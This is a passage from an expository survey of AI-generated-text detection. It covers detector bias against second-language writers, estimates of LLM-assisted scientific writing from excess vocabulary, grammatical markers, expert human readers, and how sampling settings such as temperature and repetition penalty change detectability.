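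If human writing is treated as a family of distributions, one for each writer, "the distance from humans" can mean the model's distance from all the writers pooled together, its average distance from the individual writers, or its distance from the nearest writer. In the two-word language, suppose again that half of all people use word 1 90% of the time and the other half use it 30% of the time. For single words, a model that uses word 1 60% of the time has a TV distance of 0 from the pool and 0.3 from each person. In general, the distance from the pool is never more than the average distance from its members, as Garland notes.

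Differences among human writers also weaken any guarantee about false positives. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of essays by native speakers and 20% of essays by second-language writers. If second-language writers wrote 5% of the essays in the test collection, the detector's overall false-positive rate is about 1.5%. At a college where they write 40% of the essays, the rate is 8.3%. A published rate therefore applies only to the mix of writers in the test. To protect every writer, the detector would need a low rate even for the writers it wrongly flags most often.

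### The TOEFL and GRE studies

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven widely used detectors on 91 human-written essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were nearly always right about the American essays, but their average false-positive rate on the TOEFL essays was 61.3% in the published version. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged as AI-written by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

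Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average rate fell to 11.6%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate rose from about 5% to 57%. They attribute both results to perplexity, which tends to be low in the writing of people with a small vocabulary. The first experiment is a particular problem for the detectors, because they became less likely to flag the essays after ChatGPT had edited them.

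Researchers at ETS, which runs the GRE (an admissions test for graduate school), got the opposite result with their own detectors. *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* (Zu, Fauss and Li, 2025) describes the study, which Yang Jiang led. It used 10,000 essays by test takers and 10,000 by ChatGPT, all answering the same 50 GRE prompts. The best detector was right almost 100% of the time on essays held back from training, and the researchers found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

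Schnell points out that the two studies ran different experiments. Liang and colleagues tested general-purpose detectors on writers whom the developers may hardly have considered. The ETS researchers trained their detectors on essays from the same test, so the human examples included second-language writers. Both studies involved perplexity, but the ETS detectors combined it with linguistic features such as those used in automatic essay scoring. Such a classifier can learn that predictable words together with frequent grammatical mistakes suggest a human learner, which a detector that measures only perplexity can't.

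The GRE result might depend on its test takers having strong English. Zu and colleagues' study helps check this because it used an English proficiency test, in which people had ten minutes to write at least 100 words. They trained a neural classifier on human and GPT-3.5 essays and tested it on 1,000 new essays of each kind. It identified every GPT-3.5 essay and misclassified four human essays as machine-written, which implies a TV of at least about 0.996. The machine essays contained artificial typos, which would have helped the classifier if they differed from the mistakes people make. Even so, the result suggests that learners' essays can be easy to distinguish from a chatbot's, and that the detectors of 2023 failed on such essays because they used the wrong evidence.

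### Current detectors on second-language writing

Detectors now differ enormously on this kind of writing. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, collected manuscripts by non-native speakers from an academic editing company, along with the versions that native-speaking editors had corrected. They ran 13 publicly available detectors with their standard settings. For manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence, the share that each detector wrongly flagged included:

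| Detector | Author's manuscript | After native editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE, a trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR, a trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Park and colleagues suggest that some detectors mislabel non-native academic writing because its wording is predictable. It is doubtful that this explains the highest false positive rates. If non-native phrasing were the main cause, a native editor should have removed many of the false positives, but the log-likelihood detector flagged nearly everything both before and after editing. Its threshold was probably unsuitable for academic prose by anyone. Only MAGE improved greatly after editing, as we would expect from a detector biased against non-native phrasing.

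Pangram's low false-positive rate has held up in a larger test. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran the detector on 9,687 English texts by people, including student essays, peer reviews, news and fiction, and it flagged none. A Pangram employee co-wrote the paper. The result combines many kinds of writer, so it doesn't give a separate rate for English learners.

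*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test of sixteen detectors in which learners' essays were labeled machine-written more often than other essays. It also warns that such comparisons can attribute the effects of writing conditions to the writer, because learners often write under exam conditions, which make anyone's prose more regimented. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

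The effect of AI polishing on detection has also reversed since 2023. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses an experiment in which detection software classified 97% to 100% of letters to a medical journal as human, but flagged 75% to 85% of them after ChatGPT had polished them. Second-language authors who polish their writing with AI, which helped them avoid being flagged by the 2023 detectors, may now be more likely to be accused of submitting AI-written text. Flagging polished writing is also a different kind of error, since a machine did supply some of the words.

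### What no detector can avoid

Better training can't protect a writer whose texts truly overlap with the model's. Garland works out what this costs. By the earlier bound on error rates, a detector that catches a share β of machine texts must wrongly flag at least β − δ of the texts of any writer within a TV of δ from the model. If a share s of students are this close to the model, then across all students

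average false-positive rate ≥ s × (β − δ)

Suppose that 10% of students have writing within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the model's, and that a detector catches 80% of machine essays. The detector must then wrongly flag at least 80% − 5% = 75% of those students' essays, which is 7.5% of all student essays, or 750 out of 10,000. If the university instead requires a false-positive rate of at most 1% for every student, the detector can catch at most 1% + 5% = 6% of machine essays.

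The mathematics is sound, but nobody has measured s or δ, as Garland acknowledges. He argues that his values are plausible, partly because of the TOEFL result and partly because researchers estimated a TV of 0.2 to 0.4 between 300-token passages by people and by GPT-3 models. Neither argument is strong. The TOEFL result shows that seven detectors failed, which isn't evidence that the texts overlapped. The GPT-3 estimates measure the distance from pooled human writing. Garland treats that distance as an upper limit on the distance from the pool's members, although his own appendix shows that the average member is at least as far away as the pool.

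Zu and colleagues' test can be used to estimate how many writers overlap with a model. If the TV between the pooled learners and GPT-3.5 is at least 0.996, the average TV between individual learners and GPT-3.5 is also at least 0.996. At most 0.8% of learners can then be within 0.5 of GPT-3.5, since a larger share would bring the average below 0.996. This limit applies to essays that GPT-3.5 wrote from plain requests. The share could be much higher for shorter texts, models that imitate a particular student, or essays that a student and a model wrote together.

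The comparison depends on the assignment as well as the student. Garland expects narrow tasks, such as summarising an article in 500 words, to bring human and machine texts closer together. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, argues that standardised tests make detection easier, because examiners know the prompts in advance and have plenty of human answers to train detectors on. Both could be right, because a narrow task may increase the overlap between human and machine texts while making it easier to build a detector that is close to the best possible one.

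### The human-human baseline

The human-human baseline is how well the same method separates two groups of human texts. Nieth and colleagues compared random halves of one corpus, which shows how much difference to expect from chance. Comparing different authors, genres or populations shows how much human writing varies, and this baseline can be surprisingly high.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab found that classifiers could easily distinguish papers in one area of machine learning from papers in another. GPT-4o could also often tell from students' essays whether they were native speakers. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports an accuracy of 75% to 87%, excluding essays for which the model answered "uncertain".

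Desai and colleagues tested whether a model could identify individual writers. They gave Claude Fable 5.2, a recent model from Anthropic, a single text and asked who had written it, without web access or a list of candidates. It named the correct reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, which had never been public, and the correct username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. The method depends on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Claude Opus 5.5, a related model, failed to identify who wrote any of 91 stories by unknown writers.

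These identifications put a lower bound on the distance between people. The set of reviews that Fable 5.2 attributes to a given reviewer contains, on average, 55% of that person's own reviews and, because there are many reviewers to choose from, hardly any of a particular other reviewer's. The average TV between two reviewers is therefore at least about 0.55 on a single review. Some of this distance comes from their interests and opinions, but that is also true of many differences between people and models.

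Because people's writing varies this much, a text can be easy to distinguish from the average writer's and still be well within the human range. Suppose a model wrote exactly as one person does, and this person wrote one in 10,000 of the texts in the reference corpus. The model and the corpus might overlap by only that 1 in 10,000, so the total variation distance (TV) between them could be as high as 0.9999. A classifier could then recognise the model's texts almost perfectly, even though a person writes the same way.

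A very low false-positive rate across many writers is better evidence that a model is outside the human range. In Desai and colleagues' tests, the detector Pangram caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human texts. If one in 1,000 of the human texts had come from people who write as these models do, Pangram should have flagged about nine. The result suggests that the models share habits that almost no writer in the benchmarks has. However, the benchmarks are public, so Pangram's developers may have trained it on some of the same texts, and the benchmarks may not include people who write like the models.

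The models also differ from one another, as human authors do. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. So high accuracy from a classifier trained on one model's texts doesn't show whether the classifier relies on features specific to that model or shared by all of them.

### The spread of human writing

Human texts tend to differ from one another more than machine texts do. In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured the average distance between embeddings of texts from a large detection dataset. It was 0.47 between two human texts, 0.30 between two machine texts and 1.60 between a human text and a machine text. The size of these gaps depends on the encoder, which they had trained to place some texts close together and others far apart.

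Part of the extra spread could reflect a wider range of topics. Zu and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing essays that answered the same question. Measured by shared three-word sequences and by how much editing would turn one essay into another, GPT-3.5's essays were the most alike, GPT-4's were more varied, and people's were the most varied. People's essays varied most even though the researchers had used 15 prompts for each question and a high temperature to diversify the machine essays. The human essays were closer in wording to GPT-3.5's than to GPT-4's, even though GPT-4 came closer to human variety.

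Human writing is hard to sample because it varies more. A few thousand machine texts may represent a model with a given prompt quite well, while as many human texts can leave out whole kinds of writer. Zeng and colleagues prove that a classifier can be almost optimal on its training texts and still have a much larger error on a more diverse human population. They therefore train a detector to recognise only machine text and treat everything else as human, and they report an AUROC of 0.98 on one dataset. Such a detector should mislabel fewer texts by unusual human writers, but it will also label a machine text as human if an unusual prompt has moved the text away from the model's ordinary style.

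### A moving target

Schnell calls human and machine writing "two moving families", because people change how they write as they use AI tools. Someone who reads chatbot answers every day may start using words that chatbots use often, even when writing without AI. If a word appears in 2% of human texts and 4% of a model's texts, and the human figure then rises to 3%, the gap halves even though the model has not changed.

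Comparing a model with human texts from before ChatGPT measures its distance from how people wrote then. If people have since come to write more like models, this overstates the model's distance from people writing today. But a newer corpus will include texts that a model drafted or polished, which makes people seem closer to models than their unaided writing is.

Signs of change in recent writing are therefore hard to interpret. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human texts, or 0.01%, but flagged 0.5% of 812 new articles that Pangram had classified as human. The journalists may have written more like chatbots, or they may have used a new model whose text Pangram missed. Park and colleagues found that professional editing lowered MAGE's average score by 0.130 for manuscripts from before ChatGPT and by only 0.031 for later ones. The later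 authors may have learned phrases from chatbots, or asked a chatbot to correct their drafts before sending them to the editor.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need recent writing that people certainly produced without a model. Essays from supervised exams would work well, since answers to the same prompt could be compared from before and after 2022. Unscripted speech would also help, but it has to be compared with earlier speech because people don't talk the way they write. A shift in either would show that people themselves had changed, whereas a shift in published prose alone could come entirely from the software they use.

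## Words and grammar that models overuse

Scientific papers are the best-documented case of published prose changing after the release of ChatGPT. Many scientists now use chatbots to draft or polish their papers, so words that the models overuse have become more common in print. Counting these words shows how the models' writing differs from people's, which a classifier's accuracy or an MMD value can't show.

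### Excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed a method from studies of the COVID-19 pandemic that compared the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it in each year. They then worked out what the share would have been in 2024 if the change from 2021 to 2022 had continued:

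expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

If a word became rarer from 2021 to 2022, the method uses the 2022 share instead, which makes it more cautious. It leaves out 2023 because chatbots might already have affected that year's writing.

Suppose 1.0% of abstracts contained a word in 2021 and 1.2% did in 2022. The expected share for 2024 is 1.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.6%. If the actual share is 4.8%, the excess ratio is 4.8/1.6 = 3 and the excess gap is 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2 percentage points. The ratio is better at finding rare words and the gap at finding common ones. An expected share of 0.1% and an actual share of 1% give a ratio of 10 but a gap of 0.9 points, whereas an expected share of 50% and an actual share of 60% give a ratio of 1.2 and a gap of 10 points.

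Kobak and colleagues applied this method to 15.1 million English abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, from 2010 to 2024. In 2024, "delves" had an excess ratio of 28, "underscores" 13.8 and "showcasing" 10.7. Among common words, "potential" had a gap of 5.2 percentage points, "findings" 4.1 and "crucial" 3.7.

Word use changes every year, so the researchers made the same calculation for every year from 2013. Until 2019, no word had a gap above one point. The pandemic brought words such as "coronavirus" and "lockdown", and the number of words with a clear excess reached 190 in 2021, then 454 in 2024. Nearly all of the pandemic words described the subject of the research, while nearly all of the 2024 words were matters of style. Of the 379 style words, 66% were verbs and 14% adjectives. A new disease explains new subject words, but it's hard to think of anything other than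 chatbots that would make scientists suddenly write "underscores" in papers on unrelated subjects.

A word can still surge for some other reason, so it helps to check whether models overuse it. For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), researchers had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write a new abstract from each summary. They then checked which of 50 surging words were more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals.

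### From excess words to a share of abstracts

The excess gap gives a lower bound on how many abstracts a language model wrote or edited. Call their share β. If a word appears in a share h of unaided abstracts and a share m of AI-assisted ones, then

observed share = (1 − β) × h + β × m

excess gap = observed share − h = β × (m − h)

Since m − h can't exceed 1, β is at least as large as the gap. The gap for "potential" therefore implies that at least 5.2% of the 2024 abstracts were AI-assisted, provided the extrapolation is a good estimate of h.

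To raise the bound, Kobak and colleagues counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. The gap was 13.6 percentage points for a set of 291 rare style words and 13.4 points for a separate set of ten common words, including "across", "crucial" and "insights". They took the average, 13.5%, as their lower bound for 2024. The bound was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and about 20% for papers from China, but part of this difference may exist because native speakers are better at noticing and deleting words that chatbots overuse.

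The true share of AI-assisted abstracts could be much higher, because m − h is usually far below 1. This difference measures how well the marker words separate AI-assisted abstracts from unaided ones, so it can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the two. If m − h were 0.27, a gap of 13.5 points would mean that half of all abstracts were AI-assisted.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tightened the bound. Since m can't be more than 1, m − h can't be more than 1 − h, and so

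β ≥ excess gap / (1 − h)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. Dividing this 17-point gap by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word gives the new lower bound of 25% on the share of abstracts written with an LLM. Holzwarth and colleagues chose the set of marker words that gave the highest bound, excluding sets whose estimates were too uncertain. The set was usually so large that nearly every paper contained at least one of its words. They argue that m, the share of LLM-assisted abstracts containing a marker word, is then close to 1, so the bound is close to the true share.

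An analysis of 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025 were AI-assisted. A full paper counts as AI-assisted even if a model edited only one paragraph. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% in Discussion sections and 32% in Methods sections.

These estimates depend heavily on the extrapolation. The new bound can also be written as

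1 − (share of papers with no marker word) / (expected share with no marker word)

For the word set that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries, the share of papers without any marker word fell from 17% in 2022 to 5% in 2025, and they estimated that 68% of the 2025 papers were AI-assisted. If people's own writing had changed enough to lower the expected share of papers without marker words to 10%, the estimate would be 50%. A simulation recovered the true share of AI-assisted papers to within two percentage points, but it used known human word frequencies, so it did not test the extrapolation of those frequencies. The researchers acknowledge that people may copy or deliberately avoid chatbots' words, but believe both effects are small. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents said they used language models for help with writing, which makes a high estimate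 plausible.

### Estimating the share from a mixture

The excess-word method has no direct measurement of m, the share of AI-assisted texts that contain a word. In their study of peer reviews, Liang and colleagues estimated it by generating reviews themselves. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect human reviews from before ChatGPT, and have a language model write reviews from the same kind of instructions.
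2. For each adjective, find the share of human sentences and the share of machine sentences that contain it.
3. For each sentence in the new collection, calculate its probability as a human sentence, H(x), and as a machine sentence, M(x). Each is a product over all the adjectives, using the chance that an adjective appears if the sentence contains it and the chance that it doesn't appear otherwise.
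4. Find the share α of machine sentences that makes the new collection most probable, by maximizing the sum of log((1 − α) × H(x) + α × M(x)) over all its sentences.

If the method used only one adjective, and that adjective appeared in 2% of human sentences, 12% of machine sentences and 3% of sentences in the new collection, α would be (3 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 10%. With hundreds of adjectives, the maximization finds the value of α that fits all of them best. Liang and colleagues chose adjectives because they gave more stable results than nouns, verbs or adverbs.

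They trained on reviews from 2018 to 2022 for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. To validate the method, they mixed human and machine reviews that they had not used in the second step, in known proportions. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true proportions for the 2023 ICLR reviews and within 2.4 points for reviews from a robotics conference. They also tried detectors that classify sentences one at a time, and the best of these was off by up to 6.2 points on ICLR and 11.2 points on other conferences.

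The method estimated that models had written or substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in the first ICLR reviews after ChatGPT's release. Its estimate for the year before was 1.6%, which gives an idea of the error, since the true share must have been close to zero. It found no significant rise in reviews for the Nature family of journals.

The estimate depends on who chose the words, regardless of who had the ideas. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only the typos and grammar in human reviews, the estimate hardly rose. When they had ChatGPT expand a reviewer's outline into full sentences, nearly all of the text counted as machine-written.

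The method's weakness is that researchers have to guess which model and prompts people used. Suppose the adjective in the example appears in 6% of the sentences that reviewers' chatbots write, not 12%. The observed 3% would then mean that 25% of the sentences were AI-written, not 10%. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two mixture studies estimated the AI-assisted share of the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 at 35% and 18%. Validating on known mixtures does not reveal this problem if the same model wrote the machine texts for both training and testing.

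The choice of model doesn't always matter much. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of US federal research grants, found broadly consistent estimates using models from other families in place of GPT-3.5. The estimates were strongest with GPT-3.5, which the study suggests was closest to what applicants had used.

### Grammar

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compared the grammar of models and people in *Do LLMs write like humans?* They took 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, television scripts and transcribed speech, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave a model the first passage, asked it to write 500 more words in the same style and tone, and compared the result with the author's own second passage. This controls for topic and genre and gives the model a long sample of the style to match.

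They did this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Meta's Llama 3. After they removed texts for which any model had refused or given an unusable answer, 8,290 remained. A program counted 66 features in each passage, from a list that the linguist Douglas Biber developed for comparing kinds of writing. GPT-4o's rates on some of them were:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
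|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "He left, *slamming the door*" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "*That he left* surprised her" | 2.6 times |
| Noun made from a verb or adjective | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Joining of phrases | "speed and accuracy" | 1.9 times |
| Passive with no agent | "The door was closed" | about half |

The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate. They also used more nouns of the kind in the table, which pack more information into each sentence. Llama 3's base models wrote much more like people, so post-training probably introduced most of these differences.

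GPT-4o also used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, with "tapestry" appearing in 23% of its texts. The share of human texts containing "tapestry" must be tiny, so this word alone implies a total variation distance of roughly 0.2 between GPT-4o's texts and people's. Reinhart and colleagues note that such words are unremarkable in fiction, but GPT-4o used them in every genre.

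The grammatical features were enough to build a good detector. Reinhart and colleagues used the 66 counts to train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to distinguish human texts from those of the six models. It misclassified 4.2% of the models' texts as human and 9.8% of the human texts as a model's, which implies a TV of at least 0.86. Random forests that compared human texts with one model's texts were typically 93% to 98% accurate, even when the training and test texts came from different collections. They did much worse on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, so the habits of one set of models and genres are only a rough guide to those of another.

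A word's rate can mislead when a few texts account for most of its uses. A Llama 3 base model used the name "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one text repeated it 308 times. Kobak and colleagues avoided this problem by counting the abstracts that contained a word rather than its total uses.

Models also introduce these habits when they edit people's writing. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that made only minimal edits to essays still used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. When people revised essays, the frequency of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

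Grammar gives a weaker signal in some scientific writing. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that models use more negations and adverbial clauses than scientists do, and fewer conjunctions. But a regression on linguistic features had an AUROC of only 0.65, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.16. This may be because scientific prose is already dense and full of nouns, which leaves less for a model to change.

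### What experienced readers notice

People who know a model's habits can be excellent at detecting its writing. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* describes a study in which freelancers judged 300 nonfiction articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by models given the human article's title, subtitle and length. The first 60 articles included 30 by GPT-4o. Four people who rarely or never used models for writing caught 57% of these but also flagged about half of the human articles, so they did little better than chance. Yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

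Five untrained people who often used models for writing or editing caught 93% of the same machine articles and wrongly flagged 3% or 4% of the human ones. The researchers kept these five for the other 240 articles, which included texts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro and texts that a model had paraphrased or disguised. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five missed one of the 150 machine articles and flagged none of the human ones. This implies a total variation distance (TV) of nearly 1, though with so few human texts the true false-positive rate could be as high as 2%. Only the commercial detector Pangram did about as well.

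The experienced readers' explanations overlap with the word counts. They most often mentioned typical AI vocabulary, such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "testament", followed by formulaic sentences and structure, such as a vaguely optimistic conclusion, and a lack of originality. They also noticed that human journalists keep writing "says", while models vary it with "notes" or "explains". The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected models to make more grammatical mistakes than people, but people make more.

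Individual readers were less reliable than the group. One relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing, and caught only 17% of o1-pro's articles and none of the disguised ones. Another, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, caught 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones in that batch. In the GPT-4o batch, the same reader caught 97% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged no human ones.

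The five experts don't represent frequent users in general. One of them stood out in a first trial, and the researchers then recruited four more with similar backgrounds.

### Marker words that expire

A vocabulary list made for one model may not work for another, even if the two were released at about the same time. In Reinhart and colleagues' data, GPT-4o joined clauses with words like "and" less often than people did and used more softening words such as "barely" and "nearly". Llama 3 differed from people in the opposite direction on both measures. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reports that reviews by six models formed separate clusters on a map of writing style, although the researchers had asked the models to imitate particular people.

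Marker words also become less useful for detecting AI writing over time. The frequency of "delve", which became the best-known sign of AI writing, rose from 0.7 to 8.1 per million words in the abstracts of 1.8 million engineering articles after chatbots appeared, according to *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026). *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) tracked 17 marker words, including "delve", in papers from a conference on human–computer interaction. By 2024, 11 of them were more than twice as common as in 2021 and 2022. By 2026, seven of those 11 were less common than before the surge.

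The decline of words like "delve" has two possible explanations. Authors may have learned which words mark text as AI-written and removed them. This fits the timing in arXiv preprints, where "delve" fell soon after researchers publicized it as a sign of AI writing, while less famous markers kept rising. Alternatively, newer models may use the words less. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* favours this second explanation because only some marker words declined, and *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models have abandoned "delve" and "intricate".

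If models used a word as often as people used to, its frequency would return to the old level but not fall below it. The seven words that fell below that level must now be rarer in models' writing than they were in people's earlier writing, or people must now be avoiding them, and probably both are true.

When a marker word stops surging, that is therefore not evidence that fewer people are using AI. For this reason, *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) uses only markers that kept rising after March 2024, such as "crucial", "comprehensive" and "additionally". Many of these are common words, which authors are less likely to notice and remove. The paper suggests that words models underuse would be even harder to disguise, since an author would have to notice that a word was missing.

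Updating the list works only if someone has up-to-date texts to count. Nakajima and Mizuno built a detector that used only word frequencies and no neural network, and it failed on new generations of models much as their neural classifiers had. The weakness of frozen detectors therefore doesn't come only from neural networks learning obscure patterns.

### Counts compared with classifiers

Counts are easy to check, since anyone with the texts can verify that "tapestry" appears in 23% of GPT-4o's passages and judge whether that matters. Knowing that a classifier is right 98% of the time doesn't show whether it relies on vocabulary, punctuation or the way the researchers cleaned the data. Counts also work on collections where nobody knows which texts a machine wrote, as in the studies of scientific abstracts.

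However, a model can match human word frequencies and still be easy to detect. Suppose that half of all human texts use the British spellings "colour" and "grey", and the other half use "color" and "gray". Suppose also that a model picks each word's spelling independently, with equal probability. Each of the four spellings appears in half of the human texts and half of the model's, so every excess ratio is 1 and every gap is 0. But half of the model's texts mix British and American spelling, which no human text does, so the TV is 0.5.

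Reinhart and colleagues found a real example of this in the Llama 3 base models. A regression that adds up evidence from separate features was right about 75% of the time, while their random forests, which can use combinations of features, did better. So these models' writing differs from people's partly in how the features occur together.

Training a model to avoid a list of marker words, so that it sounds less like a machine, is likely to bring its counts of those words closer to people's, but it may leave other habits unchanged or create new ones. Muse-Glimmer's vocabulary differed sharply from its predecessors', yet a classifier trained on the model's own rewrites still detected it easily.

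## How sampling settings and model size change detectability

The same model can overuse different words under different sampling settings, because the settings determine which of its predictions can appear in a text. Anyone who runs an open model can change these settings in seconds.

### What each setting does to one prediction

Suppose a model has to continue "The soup was" and considers only six words. The table shows how five settings change their probabilities. The last column assumes that "hot" has already appeared in the text:

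| Word | Raw | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.5 | Top-k 3 | Top-p 0.9 | Repetition penalty 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 40% | 61% | 32% | 50% | 43% | 20% |
| good | 25% | 24% | 23% | 31% | 27% | 33% |
| cold | 15% | 9% | 17% | 19% | 16% | 20% |
| salty | 12% | 5% | 14% | 0 | 13% | 16% |
| thin | 5% | 1% | 8% | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| tepid | 3% | 0.3% | 6% | 0 | 0 | 4% |

Temperature makes unlikely words rarer or more common but never impossible. Top-k and top-p remove some words from the distribution entirely. If people chose words with the probabilities in the raw column, 20% of their choices would be words the model could never produce with top-k 3, and 8% with top-p 0.9.

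The repetition penalty has a surprisingly large effect. A model gives every token a raw score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Common software divides a positive score by the penalty if the token is already in the text. If "hot" has a score of 20, a penalty of 1.05 lowers it to about 19, which cuts the odds of "hot" relative to any word not yet in the text by a factor of 2.6. After a few sentences the text contains "the", "of" and the comma, so the penalty also pushes the model away from the tokens that people repeat most.

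### The truncation blind spot

Garces Arias, Sapargali and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often people choose tokens that truncation would rule out. They had five open models predict each token of human news reports, Wikipedia articles and fiction, and counted the tokens outside the limits:

| Setting | Human tokens excluded |
|---|---|
| Top-k 10 | 18.1% |
| Top-k 50 | 8.1% |
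| Top-k 100 | 5.6% |
| Top-p 0.8 | 15.6% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 8.0% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 3.9% |
| Top-p 0.99 | 0.8% |

The excluded tokens are disproportionately names, technical terms and unusual alternatives to common words. Truncation rarely excludes words such as "the" and "of".

Excluding 8% of tokens has a large effect on whole documents. If each token has an independent 8% chance of falling outside the limits, a 100-token human text has a 0.92¹⁰⁰ chance of staying within them, or about 1 in 4,000. A detector that knew the model, prompt and settings could flag every text within the limits, catching all machine texts and hardly any human ones, so the total variation distance (TV) is close to 1. Even with top-p 0.99, only about 2% of 500-token human texts would stay within the limits. In reality, excluded tokens probably cluster in some texts, so more human texts would stay within the limits, and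 a detector rarely knows the prompt.

Like Bao and colleagues, Garces Arias and colleagues argue that people choose words to suit a meaning, while models favour likely ones. The rates at which truncation excludes human tokens don't require this explanation. Top-p 0.9 keeps at least 90% of the model's probability, so it would exclude up to 10% of the tokens in the model's own raw samples. It excluded 8.0% of human tokens. The corresponding figures are 5% and 3.9% for top-p 0.95, and 1% and 0.8% for top-p 0.99. People therefore choose unlikely tokens about as often as the models' raw probabilities predict, and truncation removes those tokens from the models' texts.

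The researchers also generated more than 1.8 million texts, using eight language models and 53 settings. For each text, they calculated the average log-probability under a separate model and how rarely the text repeated sequences of two to four tokens. A random forest trained on these two features had an average AUROC of 0.976. The paper's headline accuracy of over 96% is an F1 score, which weighs errors differently from accuracy. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, an F1 score of 0.965 corresponded to an accuracy of 95.3%.

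Texts from beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step and ends with a highly probable one, were the easiest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.997. Top-p texts averaged 0.956 and top-k texts 0.948. Loosening the sampling limits usually made texts harder to detect. The exception was top-k, where the AUROC fell from 0.988 at k = 1 to 0.924 at k = 15 but rose to 0.955 at k = 50, even though k = 50 excludes fewer of the tokens that appear in human text.

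A few combinations were almost undetectable with the two features. Falcon 2, an 11-billion-parameter model, had an AUROC of 0.53 on news at temperature 1. Garces Arias and colleagues say that such settings often produce incoherent text, because loose sampling limits let in unsuitable rare words along with suitable ones. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak. Their example of gibberish still received an 88% probability of being machine-written, and it came from a setting with an average AUROC of 0.997. Human ratings of the quality of 300 texts were also almost unrelated to the estimated probability that a machine wrote them (a correlation of 0.10), so a low detection score is a poor guide to a text's quality.

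### Settings that reverse a detector's scores

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, studied 37 sampling settings with one small model, Llama-3.2-3B. They took 2,000 human texts from 11 kinds of writing and had the model respond to the matching prompts once with each setting. They then ran two detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which rely on how surprising a text is to a language model. The conditions favoured detection because the detectors took their probabilities from Llama-3.2-3B itself and its instruction-tuned version. The human texts had an average perplexity of 14.

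| Setting | Average perplexity | Binoculars AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Top-k 1,000 | 74 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

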